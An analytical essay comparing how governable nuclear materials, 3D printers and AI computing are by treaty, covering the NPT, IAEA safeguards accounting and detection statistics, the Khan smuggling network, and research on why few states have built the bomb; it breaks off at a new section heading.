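# Why widely available technologies are hard to govern by treaty: nuclear materials, 3D printers and computers compared

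## What non-proliferation treaties control, and the technologies compared here

Non-proliferation is the effort to keep dangerous weapons, and the means of making them, from spreading. Governments pursue it through treaties, inspections, export controls and sanctions, which together are called a non-proliferation regime. The most elaborate regime covers nuclear weapons, and it has become the usual model for governing new technologies that look dangerous. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Whether an AI counterpart could work depends on why the IAEA has worked, to the extent that it has. The usual explanation is scarcity, since a nuclear bomb needs material that few can make, whereas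 anyone can buy a 3D printer or download an AI model.

### The bargain of 1968

States signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) on 1 July 1968, and it took effect in 1970. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Under Article I they promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state acquire them. Under Article II all other parties promise not to make, receive or seek help in making such weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment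 and knowledge for it, and Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The trade is lopsided because the states without nuclear weapons immediately gave up the option of acquiring them and accepted inspection, while the weapon states' duty to negotiate has no deadline.

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Nine states have nuclear weapons: the original five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Iranian politicians are now discussing withdrawal. On 12 November 2026 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, asked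 the authorities to study it, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran was still a party at the time. The May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out afterwards that the treaty's legal obligations still apply.

### Promise, inspection and supply

A regime of this kind has three parts. The first is the promise in Article II. The second is inspection under Article III, which requires every non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to accept safeguards, the accounting and checks the IAEA uses to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The third restricts supply. No party may provide such a state with fissile material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

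Governments turn phrases like that one into control lists, which use technical specifications to define the goods and technology that need an export licence. Groups of supplier states draw up similar lists for related fields. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broad range of civilian goods with military applications. These groups have no inspectors, and each member applies the lists through its own law, so the controls are only as strict as those of the laxest important supplier.

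International inspection covers only a small share of the world's weapons-usable nuclear material. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. It estimates that roughly 175 tonnes of this, about a tenth, was under international safeguards or bilateral monitoring. Nearly all the rest belongs to the nuclear-armed states, and the NPT does not oblige the five it recognises to accept safeguards. The regime's inspections are aimed at keeping unarmed states from acquiring nuclear weapons. In any argument that nuclear control works because the material is scarce, "scarce" therefore has to mean hard for an outsider to obtain, since hundreds of tonnes exist.

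The inspection layer can also lapse while a state's promise remains in force, as happened in Iran. In May 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that June and again in early 2026. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2025*, by Frieß, Kütt and colleagues, lists the material's status in March 2026 as "unsafeguarded".

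### Who may have it, how much, and what they may do with it

Non-proliferation agreements determine who may have a type of weapon, while arms control agreements limit how many its possessors may keep. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that those two countries hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, so an agreement between them could cover most of the total. The NPT includes some of both approaches, since Article VI points towards arms control and the articles before it deal with the spread of nuclear weapons.

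Rules of use restrict how states use a technology without restricting who may possess it. One example in Klyman and Piliero is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which governs how the two navies behave when they operate close together but does not limit what ships they may build. In another, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means to hack.

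Wide availability weakens some kinds of agreement more than others. An agreement on who may have something can achieve little once nearly everyone has it, but a limit on quantity or conduct may still be worth having. Klyman and Piliero reach roughly this conclusion about AI, recommending that governments put most of their effort into norms of responsible behaviour.

### Fissile material, 3D printers and computers

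All three technologies are dual use, meaning each has civilian and military (or criminal) applications. They differ in whether they have a choke point, an input or step that everyone needs but few can supply, so that controlling it affects all users.

Nuclear weapons can be controlled through fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, because no bomb can be made without it. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants, nearly all of which now use gas centrifuges, raise that share. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to no more than 5 per cent. The IAEA treats uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as directly usable in weapons. That threshold is partly a convention, as Frieß and colleagues cite studies showing that uranium enriched above 10 per cent could make a practical weapon. Weapon-grade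 uranium is usually enriched above 90 per cent. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium-238, the more common isotope, absorbs neutrons, and reprocessing plants separate it chemically from the spent fuel.

Frieß and colleagues list significant enrichment plants in 14 states, 11 of which had one in operation. A small producer can matter as much as a large one, because a weapons programme needs far less enrichment than a power industry does. Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta, for example, has roughly a hundredth of the capacity of the commercial plant at Gronau in Germany.

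Reprocessed plutonium and highly enriched uranium both have civilian uses. France runs large civilian reprocessing plants at La Hague, Japan owns a civilian stock of 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero therefore overstate the difference between civilian and military work when they describe enrichment to bomb grade and plutonium reprocessing as steps with no peaceful purpose, which would make nuclear technology an unusually easy case of dual use. The line between permitted and forbidden activities is clearer than it is for software, but inspectors still have to judge where it falls.

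3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds an object in layers from a digital design, whereas traditional "subtractive" manufacturing mills or carves material away (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Multilateral Export Control Regimes*). The term covers very different machines. A typical desktop printer lays down melted plastic and was already a consumer product in 2016, when the Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security gave a price range of $350 to $6,500 for new printers. Industrial metal printers fuse fine powder with a laser or an electron beam. *Printers of Mass Destruction* (Siluianov, 2024), a graduate student's essay, cites research that rates nine of 33 printing techniques as high risk. The essay singles out selective laser melting and electron beam melting, which can work with maraging steel, a very strong alloy suited to centrifuges. The wide availability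 of plastic printers is therefore little evidence of how available metal printers are.

Both kinds use design files. Export-control officials call it an intangible transfer when technology leaves a country as files, instructions or know-how rather than as a physical object. In 2023 the American company 3D Systems faced a $27 million penalty for emailing sensitive drawings of military electronics to what was then its subsidiary in China. Researchers at PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, expect that because the technology is digital, transfers will be simpler and leaders in the field will be more exposed to theft.

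"Computers" also covers several technologies that need to be considered separately. It isn't feasible to deny anyone access to ordinary computers such as laptops, phones and office servers. AI chips are specialised processors, mostly descended from graphics cards, that perform the enormous number of parallel calculations needed to train and run a large AI model. Developers link thousands of them in data centres, and the resulting computing power is called compute. Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. They are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy like any other. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model. Klyman and Piliero wrote that by 2024 many models just one generation behind the best were free to download, and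 that users could cheaply remove their safety restrictions with a little further training.

### The claim, and where it could fail

The scarcity thesis is that non-proliferation regimes work for technologies that are hard to obtain, make and distribute, and fail for technologies that are easy to obtain, make and distribute. Klyman and Piliero apply a version of it to AI. They argue that nuclear weapons and large AI models both depend on finite physical inputs, but that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders is easy to notice, while very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it.

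In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, doubts that access matters so much. He distinguishes four stages, and a user can fail at any of them: gaining access to a technology, putting it into production, fitting it into existing systems, and facing opposition from other states. His main example is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, described a design Urenco had already abandoned, and came without tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that people learn by doing and cannot write down. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that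 developed simpler designs themselves. Khan's customers also all needed the same parts, which intelligence agencies could track.

This is good evidence that having a blueprint falls far short of being able to build what it describes. It is weaker evidence that a technology can be contained for good, since Pakistan did build its bomb, and Montgomery accepts that digital technologies are much harder to contain at the outset. The lesson may also apply less well to AI, because someone who steals a centrifuge drawing still has to build the centrifuge, while someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the hardware and skill to run it.

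The thesis therefore bundles together several difficulties that may not go together in practice. Following a capability from raw input to finished use, there are five places to test it:

- **Obtaining the inputs.** Can a would-be maker get uranium, metal powder or AI chips without a supplier refusing or noticing?
- **Making the item.** How much plant, money and tacit knowledge does it take?
- **Copying and passing it on.** Does the second one cost as much as the first?
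- **Telling permitted from forbidden use.** Can an observer see the difference, and how much of civilian life would a ban disrupt?
- **Checking compliance.** Can inspectors detect cheating in time, without learning secrets that a state has good reason to keep?

A technology can be easy to control at one step and hard to control at the next. The word "decentralised" tends to hide this, because it can mean that a technology has many possessors or that it has many producers. Computers have an immense number of possessors, but only a few countries can make the advanced chips used for AI. A treaty that only had to bind the chip makers would need few signatures, at least for as long as they stay few, but trying to bind every computer owner would be hopeless. Nuclear technology has few possessors and few producers, though it is less concentrated than people often assume. Six of the 14 states with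 enrichment plants on Frieß and colleagues' list have no nuclear weapons.

With printers the two meanings start to merge, because a printer is itself a means of production. Its owner can make any part that its materials and precision allow, so controls on the manufacturers of those parts become less effective. With model weights the two meanings merge completely, because anyone who has the file can make a copy as good as the original at almost no cost, even though few have the compute to train a leading model.

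## How inspectors account for nuclear material

Fissile material is the choke point partly because the other inputs to a bomb programme are ordinary. Conventional explosives, electronics and precision machining have many suppliers and many other uses, so a government that tried to cut off their supply would mostly obstruct legitimate buyers.

Another reason is that inspectors can account for nuclear material as it moves. Nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium. If it leaves one room, it has to arrive in another, go out with the waste or stay stuck in the pipework, apart from predictable losses to radioactive decay. The material also gives off radiation, so an inspector with the right detector can often identify it through the wall of its container. Safeguards rely on these properties to audit the material, although much of it is powder, liquid or gas and nobody can measure it exactly.

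### How much matters, and how soon

Inspectors have to decide what size of loss to look for. The IAEA measures losses against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they are not estimates of the smallest mass that could explode. Some civilian stocks are far larger. Japan's 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium equal 5,550 significant quantities.

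The agency also sets deadlines, known as timeliness goals, for noticing a loss. It bases them on estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives the estimates, and the 2001 edition gives the deadlines.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
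| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound or in scrap | 1 month |
| The same materials inside spent fuel | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month goal still applies. The IAEA (2025) cited it in a July letter warning Iran that a check on its highly enriched uranium was overdue. For metal, the goal allows more time than the estimated conversion time. A state that had everything else ready could finish the components in ten days, almost three weeks before the deadline. Transport and final assembly, which the conversion estimates leave out, would narrow that gap but probably not close it. The IAEA may also accept longer deadlines in countries where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear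 work.

### Declaring, measuring and sealing

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for NPT members without nuclear weapons, a state begins by declaring all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It also gives the IAEA the design of each plant, starting with preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings and return periodically to look for changes. If a state refuses to provide this information, every later step is harder. In November 2026, Iran had still not shown inspectors the design plans of one enrichment plant, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

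Each plant has one or more "material balance areas", zones where the operator records, batch by batch, all nuclear material that enters or leaves. The national authority reports these records to the IAEA. The agency matches each shipment, including those between countries, against the receiving plant's record, so a false entry at one plant should conflict with the entry at the other.

Inspectors can count and identify material that comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies. Spent fuel in a cooling pond gives off a blue glow, which inspectors can check with a viewing device held above the water to tell real fuel from dummies. Bulk material is harder to account for. Inspectors weigh it, measure its radiation, and send small samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, where chemists dissolve them to find out exactly how much uranium or plutonium they contain.

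Inspectors rarely have time to check every container, so they choose a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for its size is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft, and D is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to empty. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. Taking 8 kilograms means emptying at least four. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four, the inspector has to measure 88 cans. For a 50 per cent chance 32 are enough, and for a 20 per cent chance 11. The agency works with all three levels.

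A thief could instead take 40 grams from each of the 200 cans. Any can that inspectors sampled would then be short, but only by 2 per cent, which a quick radiation reading might miss. Inspectors therefore check many cans roughly and a few very precisely.

All this measuring is slow, so inspectors use seals and cameras to avoid repeating it. A seal on a container they have already measured shows whether anyone has opened it since. Some seals are single-use devices with unique markings, while others monitor a loop of fibre-optic cable and log each opening electronically. Cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If a seal is broken, inspectors have lost track of the contents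 and must measure them again. The break does not prove theft, because a worker may have cut the seal by accident or in an emergency.

### The material balance

At the end of each accounting period, often about a year, the operator takes stock and closes the books. The difference between what the books say should be there and what the operator finds is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

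"Receipts" here includes anything the plant produces, and "shipments" includes measured waste. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 790, it should have 110 at the end. If it finds only 102, then 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is one significant quantity.

That does not yet mean anything is missing. If a plant handles only countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or something worse, such as theft. A plant that handles powders and liquids will almost never get zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off, and some material clings to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it. If nobody steals anything, the results will scatter around zero. The standard deviation, σ, describes the width of that scatter.

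Inspectors have to choose a line above which they treat the figure as suspicious. A low line catches more thefts but also accuses more honest operators. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the line lies at 1.645σ. A theft of 8 kilograms shifts the whole curve upwards by 8 kilograms, and the chance of catching it is the part of the shifted curve that lies above the line:

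chance of detection = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 8/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 2.326 replaces 1.645.

| Measurement error (σ) | Alarm line at 5% false alarms | Chance of catching 8 kg at 5% false alarms | Chance at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 99% | 95% |
| 8 kg | 13.2 kg | 26% | 9% |
| 80 kg | 132 kg | 6% | 1% |

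The plant in the example would trigger an alarm if its error were 2 kilograms but not if it were 8. The last column matters because the 2001 glossary puts the usual false-alarm rate at 5 per cent or less, while the 2022 edition gives 1 per cent as its example. A lower rate means fewer false alarms for honest operators, but it also makes the test less likely to detect a real loss.

The test also covers only one way of cheating, in which the thief leaves the books accurate and hopes the loss will pass for measurement error. A state could instead falsify the books so that they still list the stolen plutonium as present in some container. The balance then shows no loss, and inspectors can expose the fraud only by measuring that container themselves. The agency therefore needs both the annual balance and random sampling of containers.

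### Why large plants strain the system

Measurement error grows with the amount of material that passes through a plant. The IAEA expects a plutonium reprocessing plant's material balance to have an error of about 1 per cent. At that rate, a plant handling 200 kilograms of plutonium a year would have an error of 2 kilograms, one handling 800 kilograms an error of 8 kilograms, and one handling 8 tonnes an error of 80 kilograms. The significant quantity is 8 kilograms in every case, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not depend on the size of the plant.

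At the 8-tonne plant, the annual balance is close to useless for detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of material, because an alarm goes off 6 per cent of the time after such a theft and 5 per cent of the time without one. A thief would have to take about 132 kilograms, more than 16 significant quantities, for the test to have an even chance of detecting the loss.

Measurement error is less of a problem at uranium plants. The expected error is 0.3 per cent for a plant that makes uranium fuel and 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant, and the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. A fuel plant would therefore have to handle roughly 25 tonnes of uranium-235 in a year before its error reached one significant quantity, compared with 800 kilograms of plutonium for a plutonium plant.

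More frequent stocktaking helps detect a sudden theft. If the 8-tonne plant took stock every month and kept the error at 1 per cent of that month's material, a thief who took all 8 kilograms in one month would face a 33 per cent chance of detection. If the thief spread the theft evenly over the year, each monthly test would again have only a 6 per cent chance of detecting it, and there would be twelve opportunities for a false alarm. Adding the monthly results partly cancels random errors but not systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated scale that is wrong by the same proportion every month.

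These figures probably make the system look weaker than it is. The IAEA derived its expected errors from operating experience in the 1970s and considers them achievable in normal operation, so a well-run modern plant may do better. Inspectors also don't rely on the material balance alone. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, they may watch key operations continuously, and unattended instruments can record what moves through particular points. Madden, a safeguards evaluator at the IAEA, argues in *Viewpoint* (2026) that designers should plan for this equipment from the start, because adding it to a finished plant is costly. At a very large plutonium plant, confidence still has to come mostly from watching the material, because accounting for it cannot show whether any is missing.

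### Visits, findings and money

Inspectors visit to verify the operator's stocktaking and make shorter visits in between. Some of the shorter visits take place on random dates and at short notice, so that the operator cannot prepare. Inspectors also visit similar plants at or near the same time, to prevent a state from moving material between them and having it counted twice. At centrifuge enrichment plants licensed for power-reactor fuel, they can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that nobody is enriching uranium beyond the level the state declared. The procedure limits how much of the technology they see, because its owners regard it as a commercial secret and the IAEA does not want to spread it.

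In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, reached conclusions for 179 of them, and carried out almost 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement. For 2024 the agency had reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations and said the amount of material under safeguards was still growing. The number of places to inspect is therefore rising while the number of visits is roughly flat, at about two per location a year.

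An average of two visits would be far too few to meet a one-month deadline, so the agency has to concentrate on the most sensitive material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the method. Analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more. The agency focuses most on short routes that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

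Inspectors economize partly because money is short. The United States and China together account for 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget and have both been paying late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless substantial payments arrived soon. The newspaper gives a figure of roughly $250 million, which could be either the whole annual budget or the two countries' share. If it is their share, the whole budget is about $555 million a year. Safeguards receive only part of the budget, since the IAEA also works on reactor safety, medicine and agriculture.

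### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

This accounting cannot detect material that a state never declared. A secret plant running on undeclared uranium changes none of the four numbers in the balance, so the accounts of the declared plants will still look sound.

Iraq showed how serious this gap was. It belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections of its declared facilities while it worked on a bomb elsewhere, and inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) writes that Iraq nearly succeeded despite the inspections. Baker also finds that the inspection system of that period repeatedly missed undeclared facilities in other countries, although each of those weapons programmes was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon.

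The inspectors were doing roughly what their mandate required, but in practice the state largely decided where they looked. On routine visits they could consult the records, but they could go only to agreed "strategic points" within declared sites. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the state first, and such a request amounted to a public accusation.

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen its safeguards, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol has to declare more, including certain activities that involve no nuclear material and its exports of specified equipment. Inspectors gain "complementary access" to places outside the usual strategic points, and requesting it is much less politically charged than demanding a special inspection. They can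 also take environmental samples there. An inspector wipes a surface with a very clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a single particle can reveal work done in the room long before.

With that technique, inspectors may find traces of nuclear material even if a state moves it out before a visit. But they need to know which building to visit. Baker notes that the IAEA has limited information of its own and relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, which decide what to share. The protocol also provides for sampling across a wide area, which might find an unknown site, but the agency cannot use this method until its Board of Governors approves it.

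Baker reports no known major failure of safeguards in states with an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but an undiscovered failure would not appear in the record. States also choose whether to accept a protocol, and those with something to hide have a reason not to. According to the IAEA, 144 states had a protocol in force by June 2025, while another 47 had safeguards agreements but no protocol in force.

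In its annual findings for 2025, the agency concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that 63 more had both agreements in force but were still under evaluation. El Balad reports that for these, and for 32 states with no protocol, the agency could vouch only for the material they had declared. It could have given essentially the same assurance about Iraq in 1990.

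### How the Khan network got round suppliers

A secret programme still needs equipment, which export controls are meant to make hard to buy. A. Q. Khan's network evaded these controls in several ways. Each supplier state enforces its control list only at home, so the network arranged production elsewhere, most notably at an engineering firm in Malaysia. Trading companies in Dubai bought and forwarded goods under paperwork that concealed the real customer. The network also divided its orders among many firms, so a manufacturer might see only a batch of machined metal parts with a plausible industrial use.

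Khan's network also found help inside the supplier states. The Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers, worked for Khan for years, and Switzerland later treated them leniently. Abby Wagner, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, attributes Switzerland's handling of its nuclear smugglers to a mixture of weak export laws, greed and a narrow idea of neutrality.

Two of Khan's customers, Iran and Libya, were NPT members with safeguards agreements while they were buying from him. Intelligence services, not nuclear accountants, exposed the network. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya renounced its programme.

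The Khan affair counts against a simple version of the scarcity thesis, because the means of making fissile material turned out to be much easier to buy than the material itself. But buying them was not enough for Libya, which had spent years and a great deal of money on Khan's goods and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave them up.

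## Do scarce materials or political choices explain why so few states have the bomb?

Libya wanted a bomb but could not build one, even with Khan's help. Sweden and Italy developed their own centrifuges but never built a weapon. Any explanation of why only nine states have nuclear weapons has to account for both kinds of country. Political scientists divide the possible reasons into supply, meaning whether a state can get the material and equipment, and demand, meaning whether its leaders want a bomb enough to pursue one despite the drawbacks. The scarcity thesis is a supply explanation. If weak demand is the main reason so few states have the bomb, a treaty might succeed even with a technology that many states could obtain.

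### How many states tried

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, reviewed every state known to have considered a bomb. Since the late 1930s, about 31 states have at least explored the idea, 17 of them (or 16, according to another summary of the paper) launched a weapons programme, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states plus South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons.

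On these figures, 21 states explored building the bomb but never got it, and 14 of them stopped before starting a weapons programme. Since those 14 had no programme, a shortage of fissile material cannot have made one fail, although the expected difficulty of getting the material may have deterred some of them.

Officials in the 1960s expected many more nuclear powers. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, describes two of their forecasts in an essay for Asterisk magazine. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. A secret Pentagon study from the month before had named eight likely candidates: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built the bomb. The Pentagon also considered that year what might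 restrain states from building it (Knox and Squassoni, 2021). Of the restraints it considered, only cost has much to do with supply. The others were lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure and the hope that the bomb would not spread.

### The case for supply

Supply explanations start from the fact that a bomb needs fissile material, and that states which know how to produce it can refuse to help others. In an early case, documents at the National Security Archive show, the US State Department decided that Brazilian access to gas centrifuges was "contrary to U.S. interests". Washington later turned this refusal into a broader policy.

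Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested whether states that did get help were more likely to succeed. The study covers 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. It defines "sensitive" assistance as help designing a weapon, a significant amount of weapon-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Ordinary reactors and scientific exchanges do not count.

Twelve states received assistance of this kind. France, for instance, built Israel a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel went from a small research reactor to its first weapon in less than a decade. Of the twelve, China, Israel and Pakistan had the bomb by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

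Kroenig then fitted a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies a state's risk of getting the bomb at any given time, other things being equal. A factor with coefficient b multiplies the risk by e^b. For sensitive assistance, b is 2.093, so the risk rises about eightfold. The table compares this with three other factors in the same model, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from Kroenig's standard errors.

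| Factor | Coefficient | Multiplies the risk by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capacity above a threshold | 3.430 | 31 | 14 to 66 |
| Sensitive nuclear assistance | 2.093 | 8 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Long-running rivalry with another state | 2.382 | 11 | 0.7 to 158 |
| Defence pact with a nuclear-armed state | −1.800 | 0.17 | 0.02 to 1.3 |

Kroenig concludes that the spread of the bomb depends on whether states can get it, not on whether they want it, and finds only "modest support" for demand. That seems too strong. The estimated effects of rivalry and alliance are about as large as the effect of assistance. The rivalry and alliance estimates are much less certain, but the data include only nine cases of a state getting the bomb, which is very few for estimating so many effects.

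Assistance may also partly be a sign of demand, since a government that wants a bomb will look for help. Kroenig addresses this by repeating the analysis on 18 states that already had weapons programmes, and among them assistance still multiplied the risk by more than four. This is fairly good evidence that help matters to states that are trying, but it does not explain why Japan, which received French reprocessing technology from 1971, has not tried. The study's example of a state that failed for lack of a supplier is Egypt, yet its own list includes Egypt as a recipient of French reprocessing technology from 1980.

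Researchers disagree about whether ordinary civilian nuclear trade makes states more likely to get the bomb. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor, makes a state more likely to seek the bomb and eventually to get it. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that people overstate the link because, although a civilian programme gives a state relevant skills, it also makes a parallel weapons effort easier to notice and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. The dispute matters for the NPT because Article IV promises members this kind of help.

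### States that could build the bomb and did not

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country physically able to make a bomb had so far made one. That pattern was based on only three or four states, and it did not last.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist Kemp argues that technical ability stopped being the main barrier decades ago. Kemp, whose estimate of Pakistan's slow progress with stolen centrifuge plans Montgomery cites, later studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, which Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now match. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, summarises the same evidence slightly differently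 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writing that 13 of 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so with no outside help.

Kemp argues that the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and is no harder to make now, while ordinary manufacturing has improved a great deal. Studies that the American and British governments once kept secret support this view. A small plant is also hard to detect, so a state could build one before others had much chance to object.

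If Kemp is right, far more states could have built the bomb than did. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp explains that most of them stopped once they had the capability, apparently content to hold it in reserve. Libya failed because its institutions were bad at running a research programme, and Iraq may have failed for the same reason. Export controls made that weakness worse. Kemp would therefore keep the controls, which also hold back more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. But Kemp wants governments to put more effort into addressing the security fears and desire for status that lead states to seek nuclear weapons.

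The evidence about the past is stronger than the evidence that nearly any state could do it today. Countries such as Italy and Sweden already had advanced industries when they developed centrifuges. A country with a working centrifuge would also still have to build a plant that can produce a bomb's worth of uranium, and then the bomb itself. Kroenig's finding that industrial capacity mattered more than any other factor suggests that it was still a barrier for poorer countries in the second half of the twentieth century. Still, Kemp's argument requires only a few dozen capable states, because scarcity would then be a poor explanation for why only nine have the bomb.

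Robichaud argues that most states capable of building the bomb weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. Alliances reduced the benefits. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up the idea of building one, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Sanctions and the threat of force made pursuing the bomb riskier, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Regional treaties let neighbours reassure one another. The first to cover a populated region, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, eventually included all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean.

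Robichaud suspects that a fourth influence, the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, may matter most. This is hard to test, because many of the states that profess the norm also have a protector or no serious enemy. There is better evidence that alliances matter. In a review of later research, Gartzke and Kroenig report that Bleek and Lorber (2014) found support for the view that security guarantees reduce an ally's incentive to build its own bomb. This fits the estimate in Kroenig's model.

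Part of the disagreement comes from treating supply and demand as rival explanations when each affects the other. If controls make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, fewer governments will think it worth building. The delay also gives other governments time to find out and apply pressure. In Israel's case, French help removed much of that delay. According to Kroenig, Washington had few options left by the time American intelligence understood how far the programme had gone. Scarcity probably slowed the spread of the bomb, especially early on, but it does not explain why the two dozen states that Robichaud counts as having some latent nuclear capability have left it unused.

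### If a bomb needed no scarce material

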